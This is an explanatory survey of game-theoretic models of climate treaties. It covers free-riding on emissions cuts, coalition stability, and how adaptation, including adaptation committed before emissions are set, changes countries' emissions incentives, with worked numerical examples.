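# Strategic adaptation and free-riding on emissions cuts in game-theoretic climate models

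## Why emissions cuts invite free-riding and adaptation does not

Countries can respond to climate change by mitigation or adaptation. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for instance by closing coal-fired power stations. Adaptation means spending on measures such as sea walls, levees and heat-tolerant crops, which lower a country's own climate damage without changing global emissions. Economists study how the two interact using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They usually model each country as a single player, and they study whether a country that can protect itself will cut its emissions less and how that affects climate treaties.

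Governments will need both emissions cuts and adaptation. In their survey of these models, *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change*, Breton and Sbragia (2025) note that carbon dioxide concentrations would take thousands of years to return to near pre-industrial levels even if all emissions stopped at once. Some damage will therefore occur regardless of emissions cuts, and slow progress towards the targets of the 2016 Paris Agreement has made adaptation a higher priority.

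Emissions cuts and adaptation differ in who benefits. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions in Poland slows warming in Peru as much as in Poland. Economists call this benefit a public good because nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. A sea wall on the Dutch coast, by contrast, protects the Netherlands. It is a private good between countries, although the people living behind it share it. Breton and Sbragia acknowledge that adaptation can also have benefits that cross borders. For example, a heat-tolerant crop bred in one country may grow well in another. Most of the models leave these benefits out.

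Emissions cuts are a public good, so a country can free-ride by benefiting from other countries' cuts while making few of its own. Members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, for example, commit to phasing out coal power that has no carbon capture. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) observe that members of such coalitions bear the costs, while the climate benefits also reach countries that never joined. A country can also withdraw after signing. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) cite Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

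### The basic emissions game

Nearly all the models start from the same simple set-up. Country i emits e_i. Emissions come with production, so the country gains a benefit B(e_i) from its own emissions. It suffers damage D(E) from the world total E, whoever emitted it. Its welfare is

W_i = B(e_i) − D(E).

A country's benefit from its emissions rises as it emits more but flattens out, because its most valuable uses of fossil fuel come first. The damage rises with total emissions, and in most versions of the model it rises ever more steeply.

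A country acting alone emits until the benefit it gets from one more tonne, B′(e_i), equals the damage that tonne does to it, D′(E). It ignores the damage to other countries. If all N countries instead choose their emissions together to maximise their combined welfare, each must count the harm to all of them, and for identical countries the condition becomes B′(e_i) = N × D′(E). The free-rider problem in this model comes entirely from the factor N, so it grows with the number of countries.

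In a Nash equilibrium, no country would gain by changing only its own emissions, but the outcome may not be good for any of them.

Numbers make this easier to see. Let there be two identical countries, each with a benefit of e(2 − e), a form that Breton and Sbragia use for their own comparisons, and damage of γE². Here e runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the level that a country would choose if it ignored climate damage altogether, and γ sets how severe the damage is. Put γ = 1/2:

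W_i = e_i(2 − e_i) − ½E².

One more unit of emissions brings country i a benefit of 2 − 2e_i and damage of E. A country acting alone therefore sets 2 − 2e_i = E. The two countries are identical, so E = 2e and e = 0.5. Total emissions are 1, and each country's welfare is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the countries act jointly, each counts the damage to both, so 2 − 2e_i = 2E. Each country then emits 1/3, total emissions fall to 2/3, and each country's welfare rises to 5/9 − 2/9 = 1/3.

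Both countries are better off at 1/3 each, but neither has a reason to stay there. If one holds its emissions at 1/3, the other does best by emitting 5/9. The defector then gets about 0.41 and the other gets 0.16, which is less than the 0.25 it would have had without cooperation. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both are worse off when both defect. The gap widens with more countries. With ten countries and the same γ, each would emit about 0.17 acting alone and 0.02 acting jointly.

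The figure of 5/9 comes from a country's reaction function, the rule that gives its best emissions level for any level the others might choose. In the example, solving 2 − 2e_1 = e_1 + e_2 for e_1 yields

e_1 = (2 − e_2)/3.

The slope is −1/3, so for every unit that country 2 cuts, country 1 emits a third of a unit more. If country 2 goes from 0.5 down to 0.2, country 1 goes up from 0.5 to 0.6, and the world total falls by 0.2 instead of 0.3. Economists call this carbon leakage. In debates about carbon tariffs, the term usually refers to factories moving abroad, which this model does not include. Leakage happens here because the damage curve gets steeper as emissions rise. When others cut, the total falls and the last tonne does less harm than before, so a country that weighs only its own harm finds it worthwhile to emit a little more.

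In general the slope is −D″/(D″ − B″), where D″ is the rate at which marginal damage rises with total emissions, and B″, which is negative, is the rate at which the marginal benefit of emitting changes as a country emits more. Breton and Sbragia note that the slope lies between −1 and 0, so leakage offsets part of a cut but never all of it. If damage rises linearly with total emissions, D″ is zero and there is no leakage. Countries still free-ride in that case, because each ignores the harm it does to the others.

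### Which treaties hold together

Within a country, two parties in this position could sign a contract and have a court enforce it, but countries mostly lack that option. Barrett explains in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), that an injured country may take the offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or to bear the penalty. A climate treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that staying in it must be in each member's own interest.

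A country can undermine such a treaty by refusing to join, or by joining and then not doing what it promised (Finus 2008, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*). The treaty models used in adaptation research cover only the decision to join and assume that members comply. In the two-country example, a signatory that cheats while its partner keeps to the deal gets 0.41, whereas one that openly leaves gets 0.25 because its partner goes back to acting alone. The two-country treaty is therefore safe when only membership is considered.

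In the first stage of the standard membership game, each country decides whether to sign the treaty. In the second, the members together choose the emissions that maximise their joint welfare, while each outsider maximises its own. A treaty is a stable coalition if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Grabisch and colleagues trace both conditions to 1983 work on price-fixing cartels, which face much the same problem because a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without restricting its own sales.

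Barrett's FAO report models the game with ten identical countries. Each country's net benefit is 10Q − q²/8, where q is its own cut and Q is the world's total cut. In this model, damage rises linearly with emissions, so an outsider cuts 40 units whatever the members of an agreement do, and there is no leakage.

| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit, each member | Net benefit, each outsider | World total |
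|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty with three members is stable. Each member gets 4,600 and would get the same if it left, so it has no reason to leave. An outsider gets 6,200 and would get only 5,600 if it joined as the fourth member. A treaty of all ten countries is not stable, because a country that leaves it gets 32,600 instead of 20,000. The three-member treaty adds about 12 percent as much to the world total as full cooperation would.

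A mild form of reward and punishment holds even this small treaty together. When a country joins, the other members cut emissions more because they now count its damage too. When one leaves, they cut less. The FAO analysis stresses that this threat is credible, since the members are only doing what is best for those who remain. The threat is also weak, because with many countries, one departure changes the members' calculation very little, while the country that leaves can save a lot.

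Leakage makes the problem worse, as adding a third identical country to the earlier example shows. With no treaty, each country emits 0.4 and has a welfare of −0.08. (Damage now exceeds benefit, but only the comparisons matter.) If two countries sign a treaty, they cut their emissions to 0.14 each, and the third responds by raising its emissions to 0.57. The third country's welfare rises to 0.45, while each member's falls to −0.10, which is lower than with no treaty. A treaty of all three would give each a welfare of 0.18, but any one of them could get 0.45 by leaving, so by the two tests no treaty forms.

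Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, established the general result that when all countries choose their emissions simultaneously, stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Breton and Sbragia put the number at two or three for the basic model, regardless of how many countries there are. Carraro and Siniscalco also found that members could enlarge a coalition by paying others to join, but only if some countries had committed themselves to cooperate.

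In their later review, *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) also concluded that once countries can form coalitions, the game is no longer a prisoners' dilemma. It resembles chicken, where each player wants the other to give way but would rather give way itself than have neither do so. Some countries sign and others free-ride, though every country would prefer to free-ride. They add that the number of signatories depends crucially on the slope of the reaction functions, which is central to much of the adaptation literature.

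The number three depends heavily on what a departing country expects the others to do. The standard tests assume that the remaining members stay together. Grabisch and colleagues describe a rival tradition in which any exit ends the whole agreement, and under that assumption a treaty of all countries can survive. In the three-country example, a country that left would then get −0.08 instead of 0.45, so it would stay. Finus doubts that such a strong punishment can explain much, given how poorly actual cooperation has gone. But in this example the threat is credible, because the two remaining countries would do better by dissolving their treaty. A country that foresaw this would not leave. Some later models give countries such foresight, and Grabisch and colleagues place them between the two traditions.

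Whether a treaty is stable also depends on who moves first. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) let members set their emissions before outsiders respond, which economists call Stackelberg leadership. Members know that outsiders will emit less if members emit more, and they use this to shift part of the burden onto outsiders. In the three-country example, if one country leaves, the remaining two now move first and emit 0.29 each instead of 0.14. The outsider has to limit its emissions to 0.47, and its payoff is 0.16, less than the 0.18 it had as a member. All three countries therefore sign, although no treaty was stable when they all moved at the same time.

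With more countries, Barrett's simulations produced treaties of any size from two members to all of them, depending on the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. But treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation would gain little, a result called the paradox of cooperation. The gain is small when damage is either very slight or very severe. In the two-country example, when γ is 0.01, damage is so slight that even joint action would cut emissions by only 4 percent from the level of 1. When γ is 20, damage is so severe that each country cuts 98 percent acting alone, and a treaty adds only about one percentage point. The world most needs a treaty between these extremes, where the reward for staying out is large.

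Barrett reached a similarly bleak conclusion in a second model, in which countries interact repeatedly and can punish past behaviour. For thirty years the evidence for the paradox came mainly from simulations, until Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) proved it analytically in full in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*. The finding that very large treaties can form is less certain. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, point out that Barrett's simulations allowed emissions to fall below zero. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013) puts the limit in the basic model at three signatories when emissions must be positive.

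Real climate treaties have far more than three members, but the broad ones make modest demands, which is roughly what we would expect from the paradox. Almost every country signed the UN climate convention of 1992, but, as Finus notes, it set no specific obligations to cut emissions. When the Kyoto Protocol did set ceilings in 1997, only 38 states accepted them. The Paris Agreement is close to universal and lets each country set its own target. More detailed models are no more encouraging. Finus reports that in one with twelve world regions, full cooperation would triple global welfare compared with no cooperation, yet no coalition was stable under the standard rules without side payments. Cai and colleagues let the temperature rise over time in their model and find that stable coalitions shrink as it does.

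### Adding adaptation

None of the countries so far could do anything about climate damage except emit less. Now let each also choose a level of adaptation a_i, at a cost of δa_i², where δ sets how expensive adaptation is:

W_i = e_i(2 − e_i) − D(E, a_i) − δa_i².

Damage still rises with global emissions, but a country's own adaptation lowers it. The country adapts until the last unit costs as much as the damage it prevents at home. For any given level of global emissions, it adapts by the same amount whether it acts alone or in a group, as Breton and Sbragia show. The factor N that separated selfish from joint emissions does not appear, because a country's adaptation, a_i, does not enter any other country's welfare function. A country gains nothing by waiting for its neighbour to build a sea wall, so it cannot free-ride on its neighbour's adaptation.

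Adaptation does, however, affect how much a country emits. A country still emits until the last tonne brings it as much benefit as damage, but that damage depends on how well protected the country is. A good sea wall, for example, may reduce the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does to the country that built it, without changing the damage to other countries.

Countries that protect themselves through adaptation may cut emissions less. Adaptation can also change how a country responds to other countries' cuts, and whether leakage persists depends on the sign of the vulnerability parameter υ. Timing matters too. If a country finishes a dike before governments set their emissions, which the models call prior adaptation, every other country has to take it into account. The stable coalition of two or three countries might grow or shrink once its members can protect themselves, and negotiators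 would have to decide whether a treaty should cover emissions, adaptation or both.

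## Models in which emissions and adaptation are chosen together

The simplest models with adaptation let each country set its emissions and its adaptation at the same time. *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game* (Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques, 2016) shows that, for treaties of any size, the result is the same if countries adapt afterwards, because a country setting its emissions can already foresee how much adaptation it will want. Either way, no country can use its adaptation to influence what the others emit. Adaptation changes a country's emissions only by changing the damage it expects from emitting one more tonne.

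### The vulnerability parameter

Write D_a for the change in damage from one more unit of adaptation, which is negative, and C(a) for the cost of adapting. A country adapts until the last unit prevents only as much damage as it costs:

−D_a(E, a) = C′(a).

Global emissions E appear on the left, so the best level of adaptation changes with them. Differentiating the condition gives the rate:

da/dE = −D_Ea / (D_aa + C″).

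The cross term D_Ea measures how one more unit of adaptation changes the harm from one more tonne of emissions. If a sea wall reduces the harm from further sea-level rise, D_Ea is negative, and the country builds a higher wall as emissions grow. The denominator measures how quickly extra adaptation stops being worthwhile. D_aa is the rate at which its returns diminish, and C″ is the rate at which its marginal cost rises.

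The country still emits until B′(e) equals D_E, the harm from its last tonne. If other countries cut their emissions, the last tonne does less harm than before, at a rate of D_EE, just as in the basic game. But the country also needs less protection, and behind a lower sea wall each tonne does more harm. This effect is the change in adaptation multiplied by the cross term, or (D_Ea)²/(D_aa + C″). The difference between the two effects is the vulnerability parameter:

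υ = D_EE − (D_Ea)²/(D_aa + C″).

It measures how fast a country's marginal damage rises with global emissions once the country has adjusted its adaptation. Ebert and Welsch (2011), in *Optimal response functions in global pollution problems can be upward-sloping*, introduced it, and showed that it takes the place of D″ in the formula for the slope of the reaction function:

slope = −υ/(υ − B″).

If υ is positive, the slope lies between −1 and 0 and there is leakage. If υ is negative, the slope is positive, and the country matches other countries' cuts with a cut of its own. (υ must stay above B″, which is itself negative, or the country's problem has no sensible solution.)

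Ebert and Welsch follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in calling D_EE a country's sensitivity and the subtracted term its adaptive capacity. But the name "vulnerability" for υ can mislead, because υ describes how marginal damage changes, not how much damage there is. A low-lying country could face enormous losses and still have a υ of zero if every tonne of emissions did it the same large harm. Breton and Sbragia list several other quantities that climate economists have called vulnerability, including the total effect of climate change on a country's welfare.

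Whether adaptation raises emissions depends on the sign of D_Ea. If adaptation reduces the harm from each tonne, a country that adapts has less reason to cut emissions, whatever other countries do. Bayramoglu and colleagues prove that on this assumption every country mitigates less when adaptation is available, both inside and outside a treaty. Whether adaptation turns leakage into matching depends instead on the sign of υ, which contains the square of D_Ea and so depends on its size but not its sign. A country may therefore emit more because it can adapt, and still cut emissions in response to other countries' cuts.

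### Two worked examples

Take again two identical countries with a benefit of e(2 − e) each and an adaptation cost of δa². Many papers use the damage function γ(E − a)². One unit of adaptation then protects a country as well as a one-unit cut in world emissions would, but protects nobody else. Call this the offset example. With γ = δ = 1/2, welfare is

W_i = e_i(2 − e_i) − ½(E − a_i)² − ½a_i².

Each country adapts until E − a = a, so its adaptation offsets half of global emissions. The last tonne it emits then does harm of E/2, compared with E without adaptation. Each country emits until its marginal benefit, 2 − 2e, equals this harm. Since E = 2e, emissions per country are 0.667, up from 0.5 without adaptation. Each country's welfare rises from 0.25 to 0.444, net of adaptation costs.

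In this example D_EE, D_aa and C″ all equal 1 and D_Ea is −1, so υ = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The slope flattens from −1/3 to −1/5. If one country cuts its emissions by 0.3, the other now raises its own by 0.06 instead of 0.1. Cheaper adaptation would weaken leakage further but could not reverse it, because for this damage function υ = 2γδ/(γ + δ), which is positive for any positive γ and δ.

Now let damage be γ(ρ − a)E, so that adaptation scales down the harm from every tonne. Put γ = 1, δ = 2 and ρ = 0.8:

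W_i = e_i(2 − e_i) − (0.8 − a_i)E − 2a_i².

Without adaptation, each tonne does harm of 0.8 regardless of total emissions, E. Each country therefore emits 0.6 whatever the other emits, so the slope of its response is zero. With adaptation, each country chooses an adaptation level of a = E/4, which reduces the harm from each tonne to 0.8 − E/4. Emissions rise to 0.8 per country, and each country's adaptation is 0.4, which halves the harm from each tonne.

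D_EE is now zero, D_Ea is −1, D_aa is zero and C″ is 4, so υ = −1/4 and the slope is +1/7. Suppose country 2 cuts its emissions from 0.8 to 0.45. Country 1 faces a milder climate and reduces its adaptation from 0.4 to 0.3. Each tonne emitted then harms country 1 by 0.5 instead of 0.4, so it cuts its own emissions from 0.8 to 0.75. World emissions fall by 0.4, of which country 2's cut accounts for 0.35.

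Adaptation has raised emissions and also led country 1 to cut its emissions when country 2 does, but those cuts do not make up for the rise. Even if country 2 stopped emitting, country 1 would emit 0.69, more than the 0.6 it emitted when it could not adapt.

| Per country | Offset, no adaptation | Offset, with adaptation | Scaling, no adaptation | Scaling, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions, acting alone | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
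| Welfare, acting alone | 0.25 | 0.444 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Slope of reaction function | −1/3 | −1/5 | 0 | +1/7 |
| Emissions, acting jointly | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Welfare, acting jointly | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In both examples, the ability to adapt makes the countries better off but reduces their gain from cooperating. The gain per country falls from 0.083 to 0.056 in the offset example and from 0.16 to 0.08 in the scaling example.

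Neither result holds in general. If the offset example has ten countries and is otherwise unchanged, the option to adapt raises each country's emissions from 0.17 to 0.29 and lowers its welfare from −1.08 to −1.55. Adapting is each country's best choice for itself, but the extra emissions of the other nine harm it more than its own protection helps. The option also raises the gain from full cooperation from 1.10 to 1.59.

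The difference arises because cooperation brings the largest gains at intermediate levels of damage, and adaptation makes damage milder. The two countries already face damage milder than this, so adaptation takes them further from the level at which a treaty would help most. The ten countries start with more severe damage, so adaptation brings them closer to that level.

Published results also differ on whether adaptation raises or lowers the gain from cooperation. In every simulation that Bayramoglu and colleagues ran, adaptation raised global welfare in the absence of cooperation and reduced the relative gain from full cooperation. Elgersma (2024), in *Mitigation, Adaptation and Cooperation in Response to Climate Disaster*, finds that adaptation greatly increases the gain, even with only two countries. The two countries share a stock of pollution, and the larger the stock, the more likely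 they are to cross a climate tipping point. They can make the disaster less likely by emitting less, or less harmful by building up protection. The option to protect themselves reduces mitigation whether or not the countries cooperate, but it does so more when they don't. (In the offset example, it adds the same 0.167 to each country's emissions either way.) One likely reason for the larger gain is that protection in this model works only against the disaster, while the ordinary damage from pollution continues in full. A country that pollutes more because it is protected from the disaster therefore increases the ordinary damage to its neighbour, which protection does not reduce.

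### Substitutes, with one exception

Climate policy documents often describe mitigation and adaptation as complementary, while most economists who model them call them substitutes. Watkiss, Benzie and Klein (2015) reviewed both literatures in *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation* and found that the disagreement is partly about definitions.

*Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of "complementary". In the first, a country should normally use both measures, and should do more of both when it learns that climate damage is worse than it thought. Simple economic analysis supports this claim. In the offset example with two countries, doubling the damage parameter, γ, lowers each country's emissions from 0.667 to 0.6 and raises its adaptation from 0.667 to 0.8. Economists use a narrower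 meaning, in which two measures are complements if a fall in the price of one leads a country to do more of both. Mitigation and adaptation generally fail this test. In the same example, doubling the cost of adaptation, δ, lowers adaptation to 0.4 and emissions to 0.6, so countries mitigate more when adaptation is more expensive and less when it is cheaper.

According to Breton and Sbragia, Ingham and colleagues tried several versions: one with a single planner for the whole world, one with many countries acting jointly or separately, and one with two periods and uncertain damage. Adaptation and mitigation were substitutes in all of them. This result again depends on the assumption that D_Ea is negative. Some public and private goods may well be complements instead. Bayramoglu and colleagues suggest that public spending on infrastructure can raise the value of houses, which gives their owners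 more reason to protect them from floods. For climate change they consider a negative sign very plausible, and this seems right, since protection is usually worth more in a worse climate.

In the exception that Ingham and colleagues found, mitigation lowers the cost of later adaptation. Irrigation, for instance, is cheaper to provide while rivers still carry enough water. A country that cuts emissions today may then find it worthwhile to adapt more later, so the two measures can be complements. Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, had reached a similar view using the theory of endogenous risk, in which people's actions change the risks they face. Mitigation makes a bad climate less likely, and adaptation reduces the damage it does. When pollution affects the cost of adapting, the level of risk determines whether the two are substitutes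 or complements.

Buob and Stephan (2011), in *To mitigate or to adapt*, also let adaptation costs vary with pollution, but they do so to find out which countries would cut emissions, adapt or do both. Countries can cut emissions in the first period and adapt in the second, which is also when the cuts bring their benefits. Each country divides a fixed budget among these two measures and consumption. If the cost of adaptation does not depend on pollution, a country uses only the measure that protects it more cheaply, because the two are perfect substitutes at constant prices in this model.

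If adaptation becomes more expensive as pollution rises, a country may mitigate, adapt, do both or do neither, depending on how rich it is and how polluted the world already is. Presumably it does neither when it is poor and its environment is still good, because it then values extra consumption more than extra protection. Buob and Stephan conclude that high-income regions do both and low-income regions only mitigate. However, Breton and Sbragia describe the countries in this model as identical. If so, the result compares a world of rich countries with a world of poor ones, and we cannot infer from it how rich and poor countries would behave in the same world.

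### When one country gets better at adapting

So far both countries have had the same options, but in practice one country may develop better irrigation or flood barriers before others do. *Adaptation and Mitigation in Global Pollution Problems* (Ebert and Welsch, 2011) shows that, in a two-country model, emissions then rise both in the country with the better technology and worldwide, whether υ is positive or negative in either country. The other country's response depends on its own υ.

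In the offset example, halving the cost of adaptation for country 1 alone raises that country's emissions from 0.667 to 0.765 and its welfare from 0.444 to 0.612. Country 2, whose υ is positive, cuts its emissions to 0.647 and spends more on adaptation, but its welfare still falls to 0.377. World emissions rise from 1.33 to 1.41.

In the scaling example, if country 1's δ falls from 2 to 1.5, its emissions rise from 0.80 to 0.88, and country 2's rise from 0.80 to 0.81. Country 2 responds in the same direction whether country 1 cuts or increases emissions, so a negative υ makes the harm to the climate slightly larger in this example.

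Better adaptation technology can raise or lower the two countries' combined welfare when they act separately. Ebert and Welsch show that an increase is certain only if the countries set emissions and adaptation jointly, and even then one of them may lose. Ebert and Welsch doubt that governments promoting such technology are aware that it can raise emissions. The technology can still be worthwhile, since country 1 gains more than country 2 loses in the example. But country 2 has reason to object, and a model with a single world planner would not show this conflict.

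### How plausible is a negative υ?

Much of the optimism about adaptation in this literature depends on matching, and therefore on υ being negative. The worked examples are not evidence for or against this, because the choice of damage function determines the sign of υ whatever the parameter values. The offset function always makes υ positive, while the scaling function always makes it −γ²/(2δ), which is negative even if adaptation is so expensive that countries hardly use it.

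With a more flexible damage function that Bayramoglu and colleagues use, υ can be positive or negative. In Breton and Sbragia's notation, the function is γE² + ρE − μ(1 + λE)a, where γ sets how quickly damage accelerates and λμ sets how much a unit of adaptation reduces the harm from each tonne of emissions. If adaptation costs δa², υ is negative only if (λμ)² is greater than 4γδ. This requires damage to accelerate slowly, adaptation to be cheap, or adaptation to work very well against each additional tonne.

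A negative υ means that once a country has adapted, each further tonne of emissions does it less harm than the one before. Air conditioning shows how this could happen. Suppose an air conditioner costs a household 300 euros a year, and a hot day costs it 10 euros in lost sleep and work without the machine but 1 euro in electricity with it. The household installs one if it expects more than 33 hot days a year. If it expects 40, it has little reason to care about a 41st, which would cost it only 1 euro. If other countries' emissions cuts bring the number down to 30, it does without the machine, and each hot day costs it 10 euros.

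The example works because every hot day does the same damage. If the extra days are also hotter, or if the heat ruins crops that nobody can cool, damage accelerates and υ may be positive. Ebert and Welsch treat a positive υ as the standard case and call the alternative a "nonstandard technology". Breton and Sbragia think a negative υ may be rare in practice. They also point out that Bayramoglu and colleagues give no intuition for the damage functions and parameter values in their numerical examples.

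Bayramoglu and colleagues defend the possibility of matching by analogy with other public goods. People match one another's contributions to a public good if they want much more of it as they grow richer, and the studies Bayramoglu and colleagues cite offer some evidence that demand for certain environmental goods rises faster than income. Those studies date from 1972 to 1994 and do not deal with protection against climate damage, so they are at best a reason not to rule matching out, and leakage is the safer assumption on present evidence.

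If there are many countries, υ can be only slightly negative. If N identical countries with the benefit function used here would jointly choose emissions between zero and the maximum, υ must be greater than −2/N². This limit follows from a condition that Bayramoglu and colleagues impose to ensure that each possible treaty leads to a single outcome. With two countries, the slope of the reaction function can be as high as 1/3. With ten, it cannot exceed 1/99, and if one country cut its emissions by a unit, the other nine together would cut theirs by at most a tenth of a unit. A coalition can react far more strongly because each member takes into account the harm to all members. Near the limit on υ, a coalition of nine would cut its emissions by about four units for each unit the tenth country cut, and would raise them just as sharply if the tenth emitted more. Some treaty models get large coalitions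 from reactions of this kind.

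## Models in which adaptation is committed before emissions are set

In models of prior adaptation, countries build their defences first and set their emissions afterwards, when every government can see what the others have built. This order fits investments such as storm barriers, whose cost a government cannot recover. The models discussed so far treat all adaptation as easily reversible, like running an air conditioner, so it cannot influence what other countries emit.

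A flood barrier built before emissions are set is a commitment device, an irreversible step that changes what a country will later want to do. Once the barrier is built, each tonne of emissions harms the country less, so cutting less is in its interest. Merely announcing that it would cut less and leave the work to others would not change its interests, so other countries would have little reason to believe it. If the other countries' reaction functions slope downwards, they respond to the barrier by cutting more.

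### Solving the game backwards

Economists solve a game of this kind by backward induction. They start with the last decision, work out what each country would do in every situation it might face, and then ask what it would choose earlier if it foresaw this. Take the offset example again, with two identical countries and γ = δ = 1/2:

W_i = e_i(2 − e_i) − ½(E − a_i)² − ½a_i².

The countries set emissions last, when a_1 and a_2 are already fixed. Country 1 emits until 2 − 2e_1 = E − a_1, and country 2 follows the same rule with a_2. Adding the two conditions gives E = 1 + (a_1 + a_2)/4, and therefore

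e_1 = 1/2 + (3/8)a_1 − (1/8)a_2.

One more unit of adaptation by country 1 raises its own emissions by 0.375 and lowers country 2's by 0.125, so world emissions rise by 0.25.

When countries chose everything at once, country 1 adapted until the damage prevented by the last unit, E − a_1, equalled its cost, a_1. Now there is a second benefit. Country 2 will emit 0.125 less, which is worth 0.125 × (E − a_1) to country 1. The change in country 1's own emissions adds nothing at the margin, because it will set them at its best level anyway. Its condition becomes

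(1 + 1/8)(E − a_1) = a_1.

When both countries reason this way, each adapts by 0.72 instead of 0.667. Total emissions rise from 1.333 to 1.36, and each country's welfare falls from 0.444 to 0.434.

Neither country gets the emissions cuts it hoped for, because each has given the other a reason to emit more. If country 2 had kept its adaptation at 0.667, country 1 would have chosen 0.71, and its welfare would have risen to 0.446 while country 2's fell to 0.433. The countries therefore face a prisoners' dilemma in adaptation as well as in emissions. Each unit of adaptation that country 2 adds also leads country 1 to add about 0.15, because country 1 expects higher world emissions.

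A loss of 0.01 is small, but it grows with the number of countries, because each country can push cuts onto more others, which are doing the same to it. With ten countries, each adapts by 1.86 instead of 1.43 and emits 0.32 instead of 0.29, and welfare per country falls from −1.55 to −2.12.

Fixing adaptation in advance also strengthens leakage, because the slope of the reaction function returns from −1/5 to −1/3, its value in the game without adaptation.

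### Does an emissions treaty make it worse?

Zehaie analysed this mechanism as "self-protection" in a doctoral thesis, *Environmental Policy and the Properties of Environmental Damages* (2005), and published a later version in 2009. The analysis models two countries and compares no cooperation, cooperation on emissions alone, and cooperation on both emissions and adaptation. The second case matters most in practice, because governments usually regulate emissions and leave protection to whoever wants it.

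The published version also varies the timing of adaptation, which has a strategic effect only when countries choose it before emissions. According to the summary in *Adaptation to climate change* (Breton and Sbragia, 2016), countries adapt most when they fix adaptation first and then cooperate on emissions. They adapt less when they fix it first and do not cooperate, less again when they choose adaptation and emissions at the same time without cooperating, and least when they cooperate fully.

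Zehaie attributes the top place in the ranking to larger emissions cuts. Under a treaty, each country cuts more because it also counts the harm to its partner, so a country that can shift part of its share onto the partner has more to shift. If this is right, a treaty that covers only emissions makes over-adaptation worse.

But the offset example gives a different answer. Suppose that both countries build their defences separately and that a treaty then sets emissions to maximise their joint welfare. The condition for each country's emissions is

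2 − 2e_i = (E − a_1) + (E − a_2).

The right-hand side is the same for both countries, so the treaty gives them equal emissions however well protected each one is. If country 1 adapts by one more unit, both countries' emissions rise by 1/6, so country 1 shifts none of the burden of cutting emissions onto its partner. Nor does it gain from the higher total. The treaty already sets emissions at the level where a small increase brings no joint gain, and because the countries are identical, neither gains individually. Each therefore adapts by 0.5, the same amount as if they had chosen adaptation and emissions jointly.

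| Offset example, per country | Adaptation | Emissions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, everything chosen at once | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| No treaty, adaptation first | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.434 |
| Adaptation first, then a joint emissions treaty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything chosen jointly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The result does not depend on these numbers. *The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (2019) uses the same kind of damage function with any number of countries, and there too all members of an emissions-only treaty make equal cuts, whatever their adaptation. If the two countries have different costs, one may have a reason to adapt too much. The other then has a reason to adapt too little, because at the treaty's optimum any change in emissions that benefits one country harms the other by the same amount.

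Zehaie's result therefore holds only if the treaty requires smaller cuts from a country because it has protected itself. This probably follows from the budget in the model, where each country divides its income between consumption, protection and emissions cuts. A country that has spent heavily on sea walls has less left to consume, so a treaty that maximises combined welfare will require smaller cuts from it. In the offset example, by contrast, the cost of a cut does not depend on what a country has spent on adaptation.

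A variant with a shared budget shows the effect. Write m_i = 1 − e_i for a country's cut, and let the two costs add up before they start to hurt:

W_i = 1 − (m_i + a_i²)² − ½(E − a_i)².

If the countries choose everything jointly, each adapts by 0.25 and cuts emissions by 0.56. If country 1 has already built 0.5 of adaptation, the treaty lowers its cut to 0.40 and raises country 2's to 0.58, which is the shift Zehaie describes. Both countries have this incentive, so both build 0.5, and welfare falls from 0.41 to 0.33. Without a treaty, each would build 0.75. A shared budget is enough to make treaty members over-adapt, but in this variant they over-adapt less than they would without the treaty, so the order of Zehaie's ranking depends on more than the budget.

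In their survey, Breton and Sbragia restate Zehaie's model with separate costs for emissions and adaptation, and report the same ranking. The table shows that the ranking cannot hold in that form for identical countries. The claim that an emissions treaty makes over-adaptation worse is therefore much less secure than the basic commitment effect.

### Adding investment in clean technology

A country can also commit itself to small cuts by neglecting the technology that would make cuts cheap. Power grids, for example, take years to build, and a country without the lines to carry wind power will find it expensive to close its coal plants.

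Suppose an investment makes cuts a fifth cheaper for country 1 in the offset example with flexible adaptation. Country 1's cut rises from 0.33 to 0.40, and country 2's falls from 0.33 to 0.32. Before counting the cost of the investment, country 1 gains 0.018 and country 2 gains 0.044. Country 1 will therefore turn down many investments that would benefit the two countries together, partly because country 2 would respond by cutting less.

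In *Investment and Adaptation as Commitment Devices in Climate Politics*, Heuson, Peters and colleagues (2013) asked what happens when countries can use both investment and adaptation as commitment devices. Adaptation might add nothing, since a country that has already committed itself to small cuts by underinvesting may not need a sea wall as a further commitment. In their model, two countries invest first, then either adapt before setting emissions or set emissions before adapting. They assume no treaty, arguing that climate negotiations have not taken countries far beyond business as usual.

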